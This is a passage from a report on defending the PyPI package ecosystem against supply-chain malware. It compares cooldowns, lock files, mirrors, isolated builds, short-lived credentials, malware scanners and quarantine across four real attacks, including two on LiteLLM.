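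Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns. ActiveState's *Beyond dependency cooldowns* quotes a warning from Datadog that "patient attackers may delay malware execution to survive the waiting period", and predicts that this will become normal once cooldowns are common. ActiveState sells vetted packages, so it benefits from this argument, but the risk is real. The March LiteLLM malware regularly checked a server for new code to run, and an attacker could hold back harmful code from such a server until the waiting period ended.

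Malware that waits before running must still be in the published file, or the file must contain code to fetch it, so researchers can find it before it runs. A cooldown also gives the project's owner time to notice an unfamiliar release. Cooldowns will probably become less effective as attackers adapt, but hiding an attack for days is harder than hiding it for only two hours.

ActiveState also complains that developers can't easily control what AI coding agents install. A global cooldown setting in pip or uv covers agents that use those installers on the same machine, unless they override it. Real Python advises making agents ask before they install anything.

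### Private mirrors

A private mirror is a company's own copy of packages from a public registry. If it serves only approved versions, a new malicious release can't reach the company's machines until someone approves it. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends this for production systems.

The company has to run the mirror and keep approving new versions. If the approvers fall behind, developers will have to keep using versions with old flaws or be tempted to bypass the mirror. Approving a version without examining it only adds a delay, which a cooldown provides with less work.

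A mirror that copies everything automatically gives much less protection, and it might keep serving a malicious file after PyPI has removed it. PyPI now publishes each project's status through its index, including whether the project is in quarantine, so the mirror's software can check for quarantined projects and block them too.

### Isolated builds and limited credentials

Isolation limits what malicious code can reach after the installer has accepted it. A release pipeline needs permission to publish, but the tools that test and build the package don't. The project can run those tools in an environment without secrets, then pass the finished files to another that only uploads. LiteLLM's build did not separate these steps in March 2026.

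Builds have to be isolated from files and secrets, not just from other packages. pip 26.2 has an experimental feature for isolating builds, but it uses Python's ordinary virtual environments. These stop packages from interfering with one another but don't stop a malicious build program from reading the user's files.

Isolation does not help if the source code is already malicious when it enters the build, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. It also cannot remove secrets that an application needs, such as the AI provider keys in a LiteLLM proxy.

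Stolen credentials are less useful to an attacker if they allow only a few actions or expire soon. The LiteLLM master key exposed on 27 May still worked on 10 October, 136 days later. If it had expired automatically after 30 days, the staff's failure to revoke it would not have mattered. A narrower token on the agent platform would not have let the attackers switch off LiteLLM's protections.

The main drawback of limited credentials is the administrative work. Somebody has to decide what each program may do, and a mistake may stop the program from working. Short token lifetimes don't protect against malware that uses a token immediately or requests new ones, as the agent-framework malware did.

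### Malware scanners and the base rate

A scanner checks files for malware before anyone installs them. Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if very few files are malicious.

PyPI receives about 10,700 new files a day. Suppose 20 of them are malicious, and a scanner catches 95% of malicious files but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It would produce

20 × 0.95 = 19 true alerts

10,680 × 0.01 ≈ 107 false alerts

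Only 19 of the 126 alerts, or 15%, would be correct. At ten minutes each, checking one day's alerts would take 21 hours. The next table shows how much this depends on the false-alarm rate.

| Harmless files flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 19 | 1,602 | 1% |
| 1% | 19 | 107 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 11 | 64% |

The 15% row is realistic for older scanners. Guo and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of existing PyPI tools at 15–30%. In their example, three well-known scanners flagged both gmgeoip, a malicious package that steals system information, and gen_wrappers, a harmless image-processing package. Both packages encode data and send web requests. According to *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025), PyPI began testing its own malware scanner in 2020 but gave it up two years later because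 of false alarms.

Recent detectors do much better. Guo and colleagues' PyGuard examines sequences of actions instead of single commands, using patterns learned from older tools' mistakes. Toda and Mori's CHASE uses several language-model agents to decode hidden code and investigate web addresses. *PyFEX* (2026) follows the different paths a program could take when it runs and uses a language model to assess the result. H2GLM, described in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026), combines a language model with a graph of how a package's parts are connected.

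| Detector | Data | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless packages | 98.4% of the malicious packages | 0.08% of the harmless packages |
| PyGuard | Packages from a set of 18,137, about half malicious | 99.50% of all packages classified correctly | 2, against 1,927 to 2,117 for older tools |
| Montaruli and colleagues' detector | 91,949 packages from PyPI over 37 days | 2.48 malicious packages a day | 2.18 a day |
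| PyFEX | New PyPI uploads over 90 days | 212 malicious packages | 10 |
| H2GLM | More than 20,000 new PyPI packages over four months | 19 malicious packages | Up to 13 |

The tests on live uploads are more useful for judging how a detector would work at PyPI, because the share of malware in them is realistic. But they don't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many malicious packages the detectors missed. About 53% of the alerts from Montaruli and colleagues' detector were correct, compared with 95% for PyFEX and at least 59% for H2GLM. PyFEX's researchers checked their own alerts, whereas H2GLM's figure counts only packages that PyPI confirmed and removed, so those two figures aren't directly comparable.

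Early detection matters even for obscure packages. By the time PyFEX found its 212 malicious packages, people or programs had downloaded them 91,648 times.

Attackers can also disguise their code to avoid detection. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages without changing the packages' behaviour, for example by encoding web addresses or splitting them into pieces. The rewritten packages evaded several existing detectors 87.42% of the time. Training their own detector on such examples made it 2.5 times as resistant to these disguises. In an 80-day test on PyPI, the retrained detector found six more disguised packages than the original but two fewer undisguised ones.

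Some detectors also examine only part of each package. Toda and Mori limited CHASE to the installation script, the file that runs on import, and any Python files that it imports, which leaves out start-up hooks. CHASE also took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on a powerful graphics processor. At that speed, 10,700 files would take about 800 hours, so PyPI would need around 33 such machines to check them in a day. It would need fewer if it checked each release once, since many releases have several files.

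A company can accept a higher false-alarm rate than PyPI because it has far fewer packages to check. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to a 10% false-alarm rate for a company with 1,596 packages, and it gave 1.24 false alarms a day. Developers who can't run a scanner depend on PyPI and the researchers who report malicious packages to it.

### Reports and quarantine

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malware mainly by deleting the whole project. This was hard to undo, so they had to be sure before acting. Quarantine lets them act sooner. According to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024), a quarantined project disappears from the index that installers use, and its owner can't change it. An administrator can later restore or delete it. Between August and December 2024, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, whose owner had broken a rule against disguised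 code and then fixed the problem.

In 2024, PyPI added a button to project pages that lets anyone with an account report malware (*Malware Reporting Evolved*, 2024). Trusted researchers, whom PyPI calls observers, can also send reports directly from their own software (*Safety and Security Engineer Year in Review*, 2024). PyPI gives observers' reports more weight when it decides whether to quarantine a project automatically. In 2024 it proposed acting on reports from two observers, or one observer and one other user. The rule has to be strict enough that a few false reports can't take a popular project offline.

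Automatic quarantine can be slow. PyPI took almost two hours after the first report to quarantine telnyx, longer than it took for LiteLLM in March. It has not explained the delay, but the system may have been waiting for another trusted report.

Faster reporting is as important as faster quarantine, because even an instant response to the first report would have stopped only part of the LiteLLM attack. That report came 79 minutes after the upload. If the 119,000 downloads were spread evenly over the 152 minutes, about 62,000 had already happened by then.

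Quarantine also blocks a project's clean versions. PyPI accepted this in 2024 because most malicious projects have only one release, and quarantining single releases would have been more complicated. When a package like LiteLLM is hijacked, users may be unable to install even an old, safe version until an administrator restores the project.

### The defences applied to four attacks

The table's entries are for a lock file made before the attack, a three-day cooldown and a mirror that served only approved versions. These three defences protect people who install packages. The entries for isolation and limited credentials refer to the project whose release process the attackers used, except in the torchtriton case, where only users could have applied these defences. The table omits The Update Framework because PyPI itself worked as intended in all four attacks.

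| Defence | torchtriton, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes | Would have stopped it: the fake's hash would not have matched | Would have stopped it: users would have kept an earlier version | Would have stopped it: users would have kept an earlier version | Would have stopped it for the package, but Docker users also had to fix the image's hash |
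| Cooldown | Would have limited it: the fake was old enough to install after about 28 December | Would probably have stopped it: the developers soon removed the bad versions | Would have stopped it: the versions were gone in under three hours | Would have stopped it for the package, but does not cover Docker images |
| Private mirror | Would have stopped it: pip would not have searched PyPI | Would have stopped it, unless someone approved a bad version | Would have stopped it, unless someone approved a bad version | Would have stopped it for the package, unless someone approved the bad version |
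| Isolated builds without secrets | Would have limited it: the malware would have found fewer keys | Would have stopped it: the release build would have had no poisoned cache or old token | Would have stopped it: the scanner could not have read the PyPI token | Would not have helped: the source code was already malicious |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Would have limited it: stolen keys would soon have expired | Would have limited it: only the last two versions needed a stored token | Would probably have stopped it: there would have been no long-lived token to steal | Would probably have stopped it: the agent platform would not have held an owner's token |
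| Malware scanning | Might have limited it, although the attacker had disguised the code | Might have limited it by detecting the mining program | Might have limited it by detecting the stealer before the first crash | Would probably not have helped: the malware was compiled, and many detectors read only Python code |
| Quarantine | Would hardly have helped: PyTorch learned of the fake only after five days | Could have limited it, but would also have blocked clean versions | Limited it: PyPI acted 72 minutes after the first report | Could have limited it on PyPI, but not on Docker Hub |
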